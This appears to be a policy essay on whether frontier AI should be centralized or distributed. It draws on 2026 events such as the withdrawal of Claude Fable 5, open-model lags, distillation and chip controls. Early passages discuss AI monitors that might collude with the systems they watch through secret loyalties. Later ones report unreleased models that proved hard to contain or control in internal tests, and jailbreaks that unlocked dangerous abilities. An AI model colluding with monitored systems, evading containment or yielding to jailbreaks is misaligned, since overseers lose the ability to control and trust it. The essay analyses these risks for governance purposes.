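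Barak would put the effort into oversight and have AI do much of it. Some traits that make AI a poor moral agent also make it a good monitor. It follows narrow instructions, and its operators can erase its memory afterward, so a government could let it read far more classified material than it would show any human inspector.

AI monitors work well only if they don't conspire with the systems they watch. Barak thinks today's models mostly fail in ways related to the task, such as cheating or being too eager, and don't pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing another goal. If so, adding monitors should catch more failures. Three monitors that each independently catch 80% of violations would together miss only 0.8%. But monitors that share a secret loyalty with the system they watch may miss every violation that matters. Barak acknowledges that scheming might emerge in more capable models,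 and a person could also introduce it deliberately by giving them a secret loyalty. The natural precaution is to use monitors from different developers, which would be impossible with a single project.

Oversight also doesn't stop anyone by itself. If monitors uncover a plot and a court orders an arrest, somebody has to carry it out. If the police and the army are mostly AI systems, those systems have to obey the court rather than the plotter. Their character matters more at that point than Barak's argument allows, so a government that automates its security forces would need both good monitors and AI systems with firm rules about whom to obey.

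### How the US government withdrew Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could shut off public access to a leading model within hours. On June 9 Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) quotes an official who said the administration had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter that made it illegal to give any foreigner access to either model without a license, even inside the United States.

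The order took effect at once, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off all its customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

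The concern turned out to be a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had gotten Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. If that is right, withdrawing Fable did little to reduce what attackers could do.

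Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government had some reason to worry about Fable's safeguards. *A Fable about the future of power*, an edition of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, reports that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute jailbroke the model in a few hours. Within a few days, they had nearly found a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

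The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company promised officials earlier access to important new models, staff to work with their evaluators and a share of its computing power. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the license requirement.

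This is partly reassuring for anyone who fears a takeover by an AI company. A government used its existing legal powers to make Anthropic, one of the world's leading AI developers, withdraw a product. But the order didn't apply to Anthropic's American employees, so for nearly three weeks it widened the gap between what insiders and outsiders could use, which increases the risk from a plot inside the company.

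The episode is more troubling for anyone who fears the government. Officials acted without publishing their evidence, and the public never learned exactly what standard Anthropic had to meet. Bove (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying the government had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Lutnick may have meant only security against foreign hackers, but a less scrupulous official could use the same phrase to demand a model more favorable to the president.

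None of this shows that officials wanted the models for themselves or were trying to weaken an opponent. The quick settlement is some evidence against either motive, but it leaves open whether a court would have stopped officials acting on such a motive.

### The unpublished testing framework

Ten days before restricting Fable, the administration issued an executive order that called for voluntary testing of frontier models and deliberately avoided licensing. Officials finished the detailed testing framework in August, but CBS News reported on September 10 that the White House still hadn't published it.

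Keeping particular tests secret can be sensible, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them, but secret rules are harder to defend because they could hide unequal treatment of the companies. Transformer also reports that the national cyber director asked CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, to stop publishing its assessments. Congress can still demand answers in private, but journalists and rival developers have less information that might help them notice problems.

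The framework would not cover open-weight models, according to three unnamed people cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). It would concentrate on the cybersecurity risks of the strongest American products. The exemption would help limit the government's power, because people would keep a source of AI that officials had no role in approving. But open-weight models are somewhat weaker than the best closed ones, so they are only a partial substitute. The exemption would also make misuse harder to prevent.

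Tests for hacking ability would also miss most of what matters for a coup. They could show that a model was capable of disabling a power grid, but not whether it had a secret loyalty or what the company's executives were using it for. The framework is therefore weak evidence either way about a seizure of power. Even if the White House published it and every company took part, somebody would still have to carry out the audits that Davidson and colleagues recommend.

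### Anthropic's hidden downgrades

Anthropic's conduct in June was another test of whether a gatekeeper can be held in check. Under the policy that Konwinski criticized, Fable 5 quietly handed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that AI researchers found the policy in a 319-page safety document. The day after the release, Anthropic apologized and said it would tell users whenever a request was handed off. It kept the restriction, partly to stop competitors from copying its work and partly, it said, to prevent foreign adversaries from eroding America's lead in chips and software.

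Anthropic had disclosed the policy, though obscurely, and its aim was to protect the company's lead, not to overthrow anyone, so this wasn't a secret loyalty. But it showed that a developer can make a widely used model behave differently for some users without their noticing. Researchers found out because Anthropic had written the policy down, which a developer with worse intentions would not have done.

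Pressure from researchers quickly ended the concealment, but people outside Anthropic still couldn't freely use its best public model to build a competing one. Anthropic's own researchers, meanwhile, used that model and Mythos to automate much of their work. Transformer argues that the company's motives are the wrong thing to debate, because nobody has settled who should have the power to grant or refuse access to frontier AI.

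Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, suggested reversing the restriction, so that the developer with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everybody else could. This would stop the leader from using its model to extend its lead, which is one way of ending up with exclusive access. But it would also speed up everyone behind it, including careless developers, and it would be very hard to enforce because a company can run its model privately in its own data center.

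### Models that stay inside the company

The most direct way for a developer to keep exclusive access to an AI system is to use it internally without releasing it, and by August Anthropic was doing this. It disclosed that it had a system called Model 2 and no plans to release it. Employees were using Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for programming, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic called Model 2 one of many exploratory versions that it trains as a normal part of research.

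The lead seems to have been real but modest. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. The earlier Mythos Preview had scored 54.8%, more than its successor, so the test is an imperfect measure of progress. Axios reports that the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic may have had good reasons to hold the model back, which might, for example, have been too specialized to sell or too dangerous.

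Reports in November suggested a much larger gap between internal models and those on sale. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described models at both companies far beyond anything on sale. Many employees no longer believed these systems could be released safely, and some had proved hard to contain or control even in internal tests. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of the Axios report, employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, offer narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training stronger models.

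Keeping an advanced AI model internal protects the public from misuse by strangers, but it also gives the company's leaders exclusive access that would help them seize power. They would have this access even if the company were acting purely out of caution, and outsiders would have trouble telling such a company from one that was hoarding its best AI.

Nothing in the report suggests that anyone at either company is planning to take power. The leaks are a little encouraging because they show that worried employees will still talk to journalists. That protection will weaken if the companies replace more of them with AI. A model that its own developers struggle to control would also be dangerous for a plotter to rely on, although a desperate or overconfident one might do so anyway.

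Barak argues that training the next model and working on national security are the riskiest uses of AI, so a system reliable enough for them should also be reliable enough to release with strong safeguards and monitoring. He accepts that a public model faces attacks that an internal one doesn't. But failures inside a closed organization can go unnoticed, while a public model has millions of users and independent researchers looking at it.

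His argument also implies that if a model is too hard to control to release, there is reason to worry about letting it write the code for its successor.

A company can let outsiders check on a model without publishing it. It could give inspectors access to its strongest internal systems, let them see who was using those systems and for what, and have them report to the legislature as well as the executive branch. Only a few more people, all vetted, would be able to use the model, so the risk of misuse would increase only slightly. A secret plot would be considerably harder, provided the inspectors arrived while the company still had employees who could confirm their findings.

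## Whether concentration can last and whether either choice can be reversed

Centralization is possible only if the few who hold frontier AI can keep others from catching up, and in 2026 others have usually caught up with each model within months. Inspecting a company's internal models protects the public less if another developer is about to publish one that is just as good.

### How far open models trail closed ones

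According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The gap has averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets a similar answer from a different measure. It uses data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. The task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so at any moment they can complete tasks about $2^{4.4/5.5}=1.74$ times as long as open models can.

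Newer figures in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* show longer lags in two particular skills:

| Measure | Published | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch's index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla's estimate from task lengths | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch's test of reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch's index of hacking skill | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

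The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, an online essay, compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. It acknowledges that the companies hosting open models for the private tests may run them badly, which would exaggerate the difference. Both kinds of benchmark also leave out closed developers' unreleased models, so open models are further behind the best existing AI than behind the best AI available to the public.

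The Chinese startup Moonshot AI unveiled the open-weight model Kimi K3 in mid-July. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) reports that Moonshot said the model rivaled the top American models, and that the release rattled investors and started talk in Washington of a crackdown. On September 1, Mozilla reported that K3 was two points behind Claude Fable 5 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, at 30% of the price. K3 scored 88.3 on a test of computer terminal work, compared with 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though developers ran most of these comparisons themselves.

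Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than the top American models. British and American government testers published their findings in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) within about a week of the model's release. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

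Closed developers have since pulled ahead again. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported on December 4 that K3's successor had matched a closed American model within 93 days, but was 11 to 12 points behind the leaders on Artificial Analysis' index. So K3 changed expectations more than it changed closed developers' lead. After July, nobody could plan on a near-frontier model remaining available only through an American company's service.

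A model six months behind can still be dangerous. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on its hacking index, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

### Better algorithms

Others can catch up in four ways. The hardest to prevent is better algorithms, which let a developer reach a given level with less computing power. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's index, close to the 150 that GPT-5 had scored less than six months earlier. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh of the computing power used for GPT-5, although it labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, and Moonshot may have had help besides better algorithms.

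Running the models gets cheaper too. Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the frontier's performance within a year. Mozilla estimates that the price of using a GPT-4-level model fell about 60-fold in 45 months, halving roughly every seven and a half months.

A government could try to keep the methods secret, but researchers change jobs, and a team that knows something is possible has a good reason to keep looking for it. There is little evidence that secrecy would gain much time. The alternative is to cap the computing power anyone may use without permission, but the cap has to keep falling as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls. If that requirement fell by two-thirds each year, a cap of $10^{26}$ operations would have to drop to about $4\times10^{23}$ after five years. That is less than a tenth of what Epoch thinks Kimi K2.5 needed,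 so the regulator would be licensing fairly ordinary companies.

### Distillation

Distillation is quicker because the new model learns from a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so developers there have gone through resellers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes one reseller network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. It also reports that the Chinese company MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

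American developers can detect and disrupt these campaigns. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026) explains that Anthropic now restricts customers from editing a conversation's history, which can be used to extract the model's written reasoning. The company also looks for bulk extraction and charges for some of the requests it blocks.

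Cutting the data available to distillers by 90% probably reduces the copy's abilities by less than 90%. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports an Anthropic experiment in which a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, while one trained only on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. Anthropic also warns that distillers can switch to a developer with weaker defenses. It says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away, so a competitor short of money might prefer to keep them as customers.

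The best evidence that defenses against distillation matter comes from researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, one of their targets. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, drawing on reporting by The Information, says these researchers estimated in October that the American lead, then about three to six months, could grow to nine months if distillation became impossible. That would be a real gain, but a few more months would not give American developers a monopoly.

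### Theft

A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model. A merged project would be harder to steal from but a more valuable target, and Forethought adds that attacks might begin earlier, before the project had finished its defenses. A government could improve security without a merger by providing it to several companies or requiring it of them. The companies would have a huge commercial incentive to comply, and research might make strong security cheaper for all of them.

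Keeping a lasting monopoly on advanced AI requires stopping every theft. If thieves had a 10% chance of success each year, the chance of at least one theft in five years would be 41%. One theft would end the monopoly on that model but not necessarily the developer's lead, because the stolen copy would go out of date and a thief without chips couldn't do much to improve it. Outsiders can't judge how good the laboratories' security is, because victims may not notice a theft and have reasons not to announce one.

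### Independent development and chip controls

The last way to catch up is to build a comparable model from scratch, which takes many chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and there is fairly strong evidence that this has limited China's computing power.

In November, Cottier and Bye used satellite images to estimate the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI data centers, run by the chipmaker Huawei in Inner Mongolia (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, 2026). They counted the cooling units to estimate how much electricity the equipment inside could use, then combined this with Huawei's chip sales to estimate how many chips were running. Their estimate was about 105,000 Huawei 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, together equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity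 of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

Their 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or very roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2, so the site is much smaller than Colossus 2 even at the top of the range. A single site doesn't show China's total computing power, but they found only two others in the country likely to match or slightly exceed it. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia.

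Chinese developers could rent American chips in other countries, which makes their lag of only a few months less surprising. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites an estimate that China would get the equivalent of a million H100s this way in 2026, about twelve times the capacity of Huawei's site. Parekh reports that Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power from data centers outside China, and that this computing power was vital for training Kimi K3. So K3 isn't good evidence that chip controls fail, since Moonshot trained it partly on chips that the controls didn't cover.

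The US government moved to close this gap on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centers now need a license to provide companies headquartered in China with "significant" computing power from advanced chips. Exports of the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need licenses, though many American-owned buyers are exempt. Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal in Indonesia, according to Parekh. Whether the lag grows won't be clear until at least the next generation of models.

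Governments can also undo these controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. American regulators approved some sales of advanced chips, but Brookings' *Ball game’s over* (2026) reports that the Chinese authorities wouldn't let companies buy them. China seems to accept a shortage now in order to build an industry that American controls can't restrict, so the controls may work better this decade than next.

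Chip controls on China also don't stop American companies from releasing open models. Zhou reports that the American startup Reflection AI, in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released its first open-weight model in October. A government that wanted only a few organizations to have frontier AI would also have to stop its own companies from publishing their model weights.

### The proposal to restrict Chinese models

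The Trump administration considered acting against Chinese open models before Kimi K3 existed. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several plans from 2025. One would have put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would effectively have barred Americans from using their models without a license. Another would have let American companies host the models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all the plans.

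K3 revived the idea in July, after some of those officials had left. Technology companies objected loudly. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred to ban specific models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source* reports that industry officials expected nothing drastic before Xi Jinping's visit in September.

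The August testing framework did not apply to open models, including Chinese ones, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that this didn't settle whether Americans could use them. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reported on August 28 that the White House was still considering a ban. Mozilla's September report says Washington "debated a ban and declined it", which is a little too definite. Zhou reports that by mid-October the government simply hadn't imposed one, and hadn't put any Chinese developer of open models on the Entity List over distillation.

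When Zhou wrote, Congress was considering narrower limits. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on October 1, would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese AI models, or software built on them. The Senate's defense bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese companies, or any models substantially derived from those.

These bills could protect the government from hidden flaws in Chinese models, but they wouldn't do much to centralize AI. Even a full ban would have come late. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. A ban could have moved many American businesses to other suppliers, but it couldn't have deleted the copies people had already downloaded.

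### Keeping a lead without keeping a secret

A few companies can therefore stay ahead for years even though each of their models' capabilities spreads within months. Some threats depend on the companies' lead, and others on how quickly capabilities spread. A terrorist, for example, needs only a model good enough to help make a pathogen, not the best one. Centralization delays the wide availability of such a model, which is useful if people spend the time preparing defenses. But the model will still become widely available unless somebody stops all four routes.

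Somebody trying to seize power cares more about being ahead of everyone else. A project that stays a year ahead keeps that advantage even if the public can download everything it had last year. So centralization's protection against misuse tends to wear off, while the danger of concentrated power can last as long as the lead does. This is a serious objection to centralization, at least for anyone who hopes it will keep dangerous abilities scarce forever.

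The argument would be weaker if progress sped up a lot. By Mozilla's figures, open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, so they can now do tasks a bit more than half as long. If the length of tasks AI can do doubled every two months, the same lag would reduce that to less than a quarter. A project that used its own models to improve itself might also lengthen the lag, or reach something so dangerous that even a few months of exclusive access would be decisive. Open developers could also stop publishing their weights. Moonshot and DeepSeek release theirs by choice, and the Chinese government could order them to stop.

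### What nobody can undo

Nobody can recall weights once a developer has published them, but Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right point. In June the Commerce Department could make Anthropic switch off Fable 5 by sending a letter, because the model ran on servers Anthropic controlled. The same letter to Moonshot would have had no effect on copies of K3.

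A policy of openness is easier to reverse than the release of a model. A government that regretted last year's open models could still restrict next year's, and the old ones would gradually matter less as defenses improved. But a released model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen will always be able to do so.

Centralization looks easier to undo than distribution, because a legislature can split up a national project and the project can publish its model weights within hours. But if a small group had already used the project to secure permanent control, nobody else could reverse the decision.

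The two mistakes also differ in how visible they are. Everyone can see when a company publishes a model, but a project might become too powerful to stop without anyone outside it noticing, and possibly without its own leaders noticing.

### Option value

Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until you know more. Suppose a developer has a model with a 5% chance of being catastrophically dangerous once released. Publishing it is worth 10 if it is safe and −100 if it isn't. Publishing now is worth

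$$0.95\times10-0.05\times100=4.5$$

This is positive, so a simple comparison of costs and benefits says to publish. But suppose that a year of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, and that waiting reduces the benefit of a safe release from 10 to 8. The developer then publishes only if the model is safe, and waiting is worth

$$0.95\times8=7.6$$

The extra 3.1 is the option value. It comes from being able to change course after bad news, so it disappears if the tests don't reveal anything. In this example, waiting is better only if the tests would catch more than 38% of dangerous models.

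The same calculation applies to merging all the laboratories into one project. A project whose leaders would take lasting control corresponds to the dangerous model, and a year spent finding out whether audits for secret loyalties work corresponds to the testing. A government can usually still merge the laboratories after that year, but if it merges them now, it may not be able to separate them later.

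Caution therefore makes sense about both extremes, but waiting has risks too. While a government waits to centralize, open models keep improving, and eventually there may be nothing left to keep secret. Companies' lead over the public may also grow if they wait to publish. Waiting is useful only if neither irreversible event is likely to happen in the meantime and somebody uses the time to learn something.

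Some measures provide much of the benefit of full centralization or full distribution without being permanent. A company can give millions of people access to a model on its own servers and withdraw that access the same day if something goes wrong. A government facing an emergency can take temporary powers over several companies without merging the companies.

### Restricting now and opening later

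Supporters of restriction can argue that it is always safer to start with closed models and open them once the danger has passed, because a closed model can be released at any time and a release can't be undone. This is a good argument about a single model held by one of several companies. But opening up a whole industry would require somebody to have both the power and a reason to do so later.

The leaders of a central project could open it to others, but the further ahead they got, the more they would lose by sharing, and they could always delay by finding another risk to study. The president could also open it, at least at first, but few presidents would want to give up an exclusive source of military and political advantage. Most of the people with a strong reason to open the project, such as excluded companies, foreign governments and ordinary citizens, wouldn't have the model weights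 or any way to get them. A legislature might have both the power and the motive, since its members answer to voters, but its power would shrink as the project's grew.

The record so far is more encouraging than this suggests, because governments have loosened restrictions. The Commerce Department let Fable 5 return within three weeks, and American regulators approved chip sales to China that they had earlier tried to prevent. In both cases, a company with a lot of money at stake pushed for the change. Companies also tend to publish weights when they have something to gain. Meta returned to open models while it was trying to catch up, and Nvidia supports open models because they help it sell chips.

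A single project would remove most of the people who have a reason to push for openness. No struggling competitor would publish to win customers, and nobody would lose sales if the project stayed closed. A promise to open up later would be as easy to break as the project's other limits.

Restricting first is much safer if the restriction ends by default. For example, a law could let the government's control over several companies expire after a year unless the legislature voted to renew it. Separate, permanent rules could cover models that tests had shown could help make a pathogen. The companies would still have their own chips and staff, so they could resume work the day the government's control expired. If the government had merged them, one project would have all the chips when control expired, and no one would be ready to compete with it.

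## How to choose when neither option is safest against every threat

Legislators may still disagree about which threat is worst when they have to decide whether to renew a temporary restriction on AI companies. If one option were safest against every threat, they could choose it without settling that disagreement, but neither centralization nor distribution is. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) calls choosing in such cases the "fundamentally hard part" of deciding under uncertainty. Such a choice requires people to estimate how likely each catastrophe is under each option, and how bad it would be.

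### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative. They show how the reasoning works and are not forecasts.

| Catastrophe | Chance if centralized | Chance if distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 2% | 8% |
| Loss of control | 8% | 12% |
| Lasting dictatorship | 15% | 4% |

The second row assumes that fewer developers would take more care, which is disputed.

The usual way to combine such numbers is expected loss: multiply the probability of each outcome by how bad it is, then add up the results. Count misuse and loss of control as equally bad, so that each percentage point of either adds 1 to the total, and count a lasting dictatorship as $w$ times as bad. The expected losses are then

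$$\text{centralized: } 2+8+15w=10+15w$$

$$\text{distributed: } 8+12+4w=20+4w$$

The two options are equal when $11w=10$, or $w\approx0.91$. Centralizing is better below that value and distributing is better above it. Two people could accept every probability in the table and still choose differently if the first thinks a lasting dictatorship would be four-fifths as bad as the other catastrophes and the second thinks it would be just as bad.

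Only the differences between the columns affect the choice. Centralizing lowers misuse risk by 6 points and loss-of-control risk by 4, but raises dictatorship risk by 11. If loss of control became 10 points more likely under both options, the world would be much more dangerous, but the better option would be the same.

### Expected loss and minimax regret

Another rule is minimax regret. An option's regret is how much worse it does than the best available option in a given case, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. With $w=0.8$, and treating each threat as a separate case, the two rules disagree:

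| | Loss if centralized | Loss if distributed | Regret from centralizing | Regret from distributing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 2 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Loss of control | 8 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Lasting dictatorship | 12 | 3.2 | 8.8 | 0 |
| **Total loss** | **22.0** | **23.2** | | |
| **Largest regret** | | | **8.8** | **6** |

Distributing does worse than centralizing on two threats, by 6 and by 4, and centralizing does worse on one, by 8.8. Expected loss favors centralizing because distributing's disadvantages add up to 10, which is more than 8.8. Minimax regret favors distributing because it depends only on the largest disadvantage of each option, and 6 is less than 8.8. The two rules give different answers whenever $w$ is between about 0.55 and 0.91.

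Applying minimax regret to threats in this way has a serious flaw. The answer depends on how the government divides the threats into rows, which should not determine whether a country merges its AI laboratories. If the government put misuse and loss of control in a single row, the regret from distributing would be 10 and the rule would favor centralizing. The rule would also favor centralizing if the government split dictatorship into coups by companies and coups by officials, with half of the difference in each row, because the largest regret from centralizing would fall to 4.4.

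The standard rule compares possible states of the world instead of threats. For example, there might be an 80% chance that a dictatorship would eventually fall, making $w$ equal to 0.5, and a 20% chance that it would be permanent and cruel, making $w$ equal to 2. The average $w$ is still 0.8, so the expected losses are still 22.0 and 23.2, and expected loss still favors centralizing. But the regrets are now:

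| State of the world | Loss if centralized | Loss if distributed | Regret from the worse choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w=0.5$ | 17.5 | 22 | 4.5, from distributing |
| $w=2$ | 40 | 28 | 12, from centralizing |

Minimax regret favors distributing, and this time it disagrees with expected loss for a substantive reason. Expected loss gives the permanent dictatorship less weight because it is less likely, whereas minimax regret ignores the 80% and 20% probabilities. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains that expected loss requires someone to assign a subjective probability to every state. Minimax regret is therefore attractive when nobody can defend those probabilities, but it is a poor rule when somebody can, because a state with a 1% chance can determine the choice even when the other state has a 99% chance.

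Climate researchers have the same problem with rival models of the economy and the atmosphere. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) chooses among emissions policies using minimax regret, and also by minimizing average regret. The second method always picks the same policy as minimizing expected loss with equal weights, because the best achievable result in each state doesn't depend on which policy the government chooses.

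It seems reasonable to use expected loss as the main rule and minimax regret over states as a check. If they lead to different choices, the decision depends on an unlikely but very bad state, and it is worth finding out how unlikely that state is.

### Testing a compromise

A government that can't decide between two extremes will be tempted to choose something in between. Here are two compromises, along with the option of tossing a coin to choose between the extremes:

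| Option | Misuse | Loss of control | Dictatorship | Total loss at $w=0.8$ | Largest regret on one threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | 2% | 8% | 15% | 22.0 | 8.8 |
| Distributed | 8% | 12% | 4% | 23.2 | 6 |
| Compromise A | 4% | 9% | 7% | 18.6 | 2.4 |
| Compromise B | 6% | 11% | 10% | 25.0 | 4.8 |
| Coin toss | 5% | 10% | 9.5% | 22.6 | 4.4 |

On every threat, one of the extremes does slightly better than Compromise A, but Compromise A avoids a large loss on any threat and has the lowest total. Its total remains the lowest for any $w$ between about 0.38 and 2.33, so people who disagree a great deal about dictatorship could still agree on it.

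Compromise B looks just as moderate, but its total is the worst of all. Minimax regret across threats would still rank it above both extremes, because only one of its three medium-sized shortfalls counts under that rule. Even a coin toss beats both extremes under the same rule. So a government that applies the rule to threats will tend to prefer almost any compromise, even a bad one, to either extreme.

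Comparing each compromise with the coin toss is a better test because it doesn't require anyone to agree on $w$. The coin toss is the average of the two extremes. Compromise B is worse than the coin toss on every row, so it is worse than at least one extreme whatever $w$ is. Compromise A is better than the coin toss on every row, so it always beats at least one extreme, though not always both.

Several regulated companies could turn out like A under a competent regulator, or like B under a captured one.

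Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a different compromise. Several countries would share a project with a monopoly on AGI, designed so that the leading country couldn't easily slide into dictatorship. Its author thinks most of the benefit comes from those two features. In the worked example, such a project might keep the centralized figures for misuse and loss of control. To beat compromise A, it would then have to cut the risk of dictatorship by more than a quarter, from 15% to below 10.75%. That would probably require member countries that could stop the leader.

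### How bad a lasting dictatorship would be

If the misuse and loss-of-control catastrophes mean human extinction, $w$ compares dictatorship with extinction. A simple way to estimate it is

$$w=(1-q)(1-R)$$

where $q$ is how good life under the regime would be as a fraction of life in a free society, and $R$ is the chance that people would recover their freedom while most of humanity's future was still ahead of them.

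| Life under the regime | No chance of recovery | 25% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as good as free life ($q=0.5$) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| No better than not existing ($q=0$) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Much worse than not existing ($q=-0.5$) | 1.50 | 1.13 | 0.75 |

Only three of the nine values are above 0.91, so distributing has the lower expected loss only if life under the regime would be terrible and recovery unlikely. The formula leaves out the harm the regime does before it falls, which could be dreadful. The Khmer Rouge, for example, ruled Cambodia for only four years but killed about a quarter of the population.

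Using the formula also means assuming that the long future matters most. Some philosophers think extinction is bad only because of the deaths and suffering involved, while others think the loss of all later generations is far worse. On the second view, two centuries of dictatorship followed by recovery would be a small loss compared with extinction. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now would consider dictatorship a greater loss than that, because a sixty-year regime would last for the rest of most of those people's lives. They might still consider extinction worse, because the regime would leave many people alive.

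History gives some reason to expect recovery from totalitarian rule. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* notes that no totalitarian regime has lasted much more than a century, because foreign enemies, resistance at home and trouble over the succession have brought them down. It also explains how AI could remove all three threats. A state with far better weapons has little to fear from foreigners, surveillance can find dissidents early, and a dictator could hand power to an AI system that never dies or changes its goals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that rulers have always had to worry that their supporters' loyalty would waver, but AI might let them store and copy an entire regime.

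Small changes in a regime's annual chance of falling make a large difference to how long it is likely to last. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has a 37% chance of surviving a century. If AI cut the annual chance to 0.1%, the regime would have a 90% chance of surviving a century and a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years.

Recovering from a dictatorship might also be harder in the centralized world. If several countries and companies had advanced AI, a dictator in one of them would still have rivals, whereas a dictator who controlled the only project might not. If $w$ were 1 for a dictatorship in the centralized world and 0.5 in the distributed one, the expected loss would be 25 for centralizing and 22 for distributing, which favors distributing. A centralized project could reduce its expected loss by making recovery easier. Forethought recommends that the first AGI project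 have an explicitly temporary arrangement, with countries settling the permanent one later. That would help only if the project's leaders gave up power on time.

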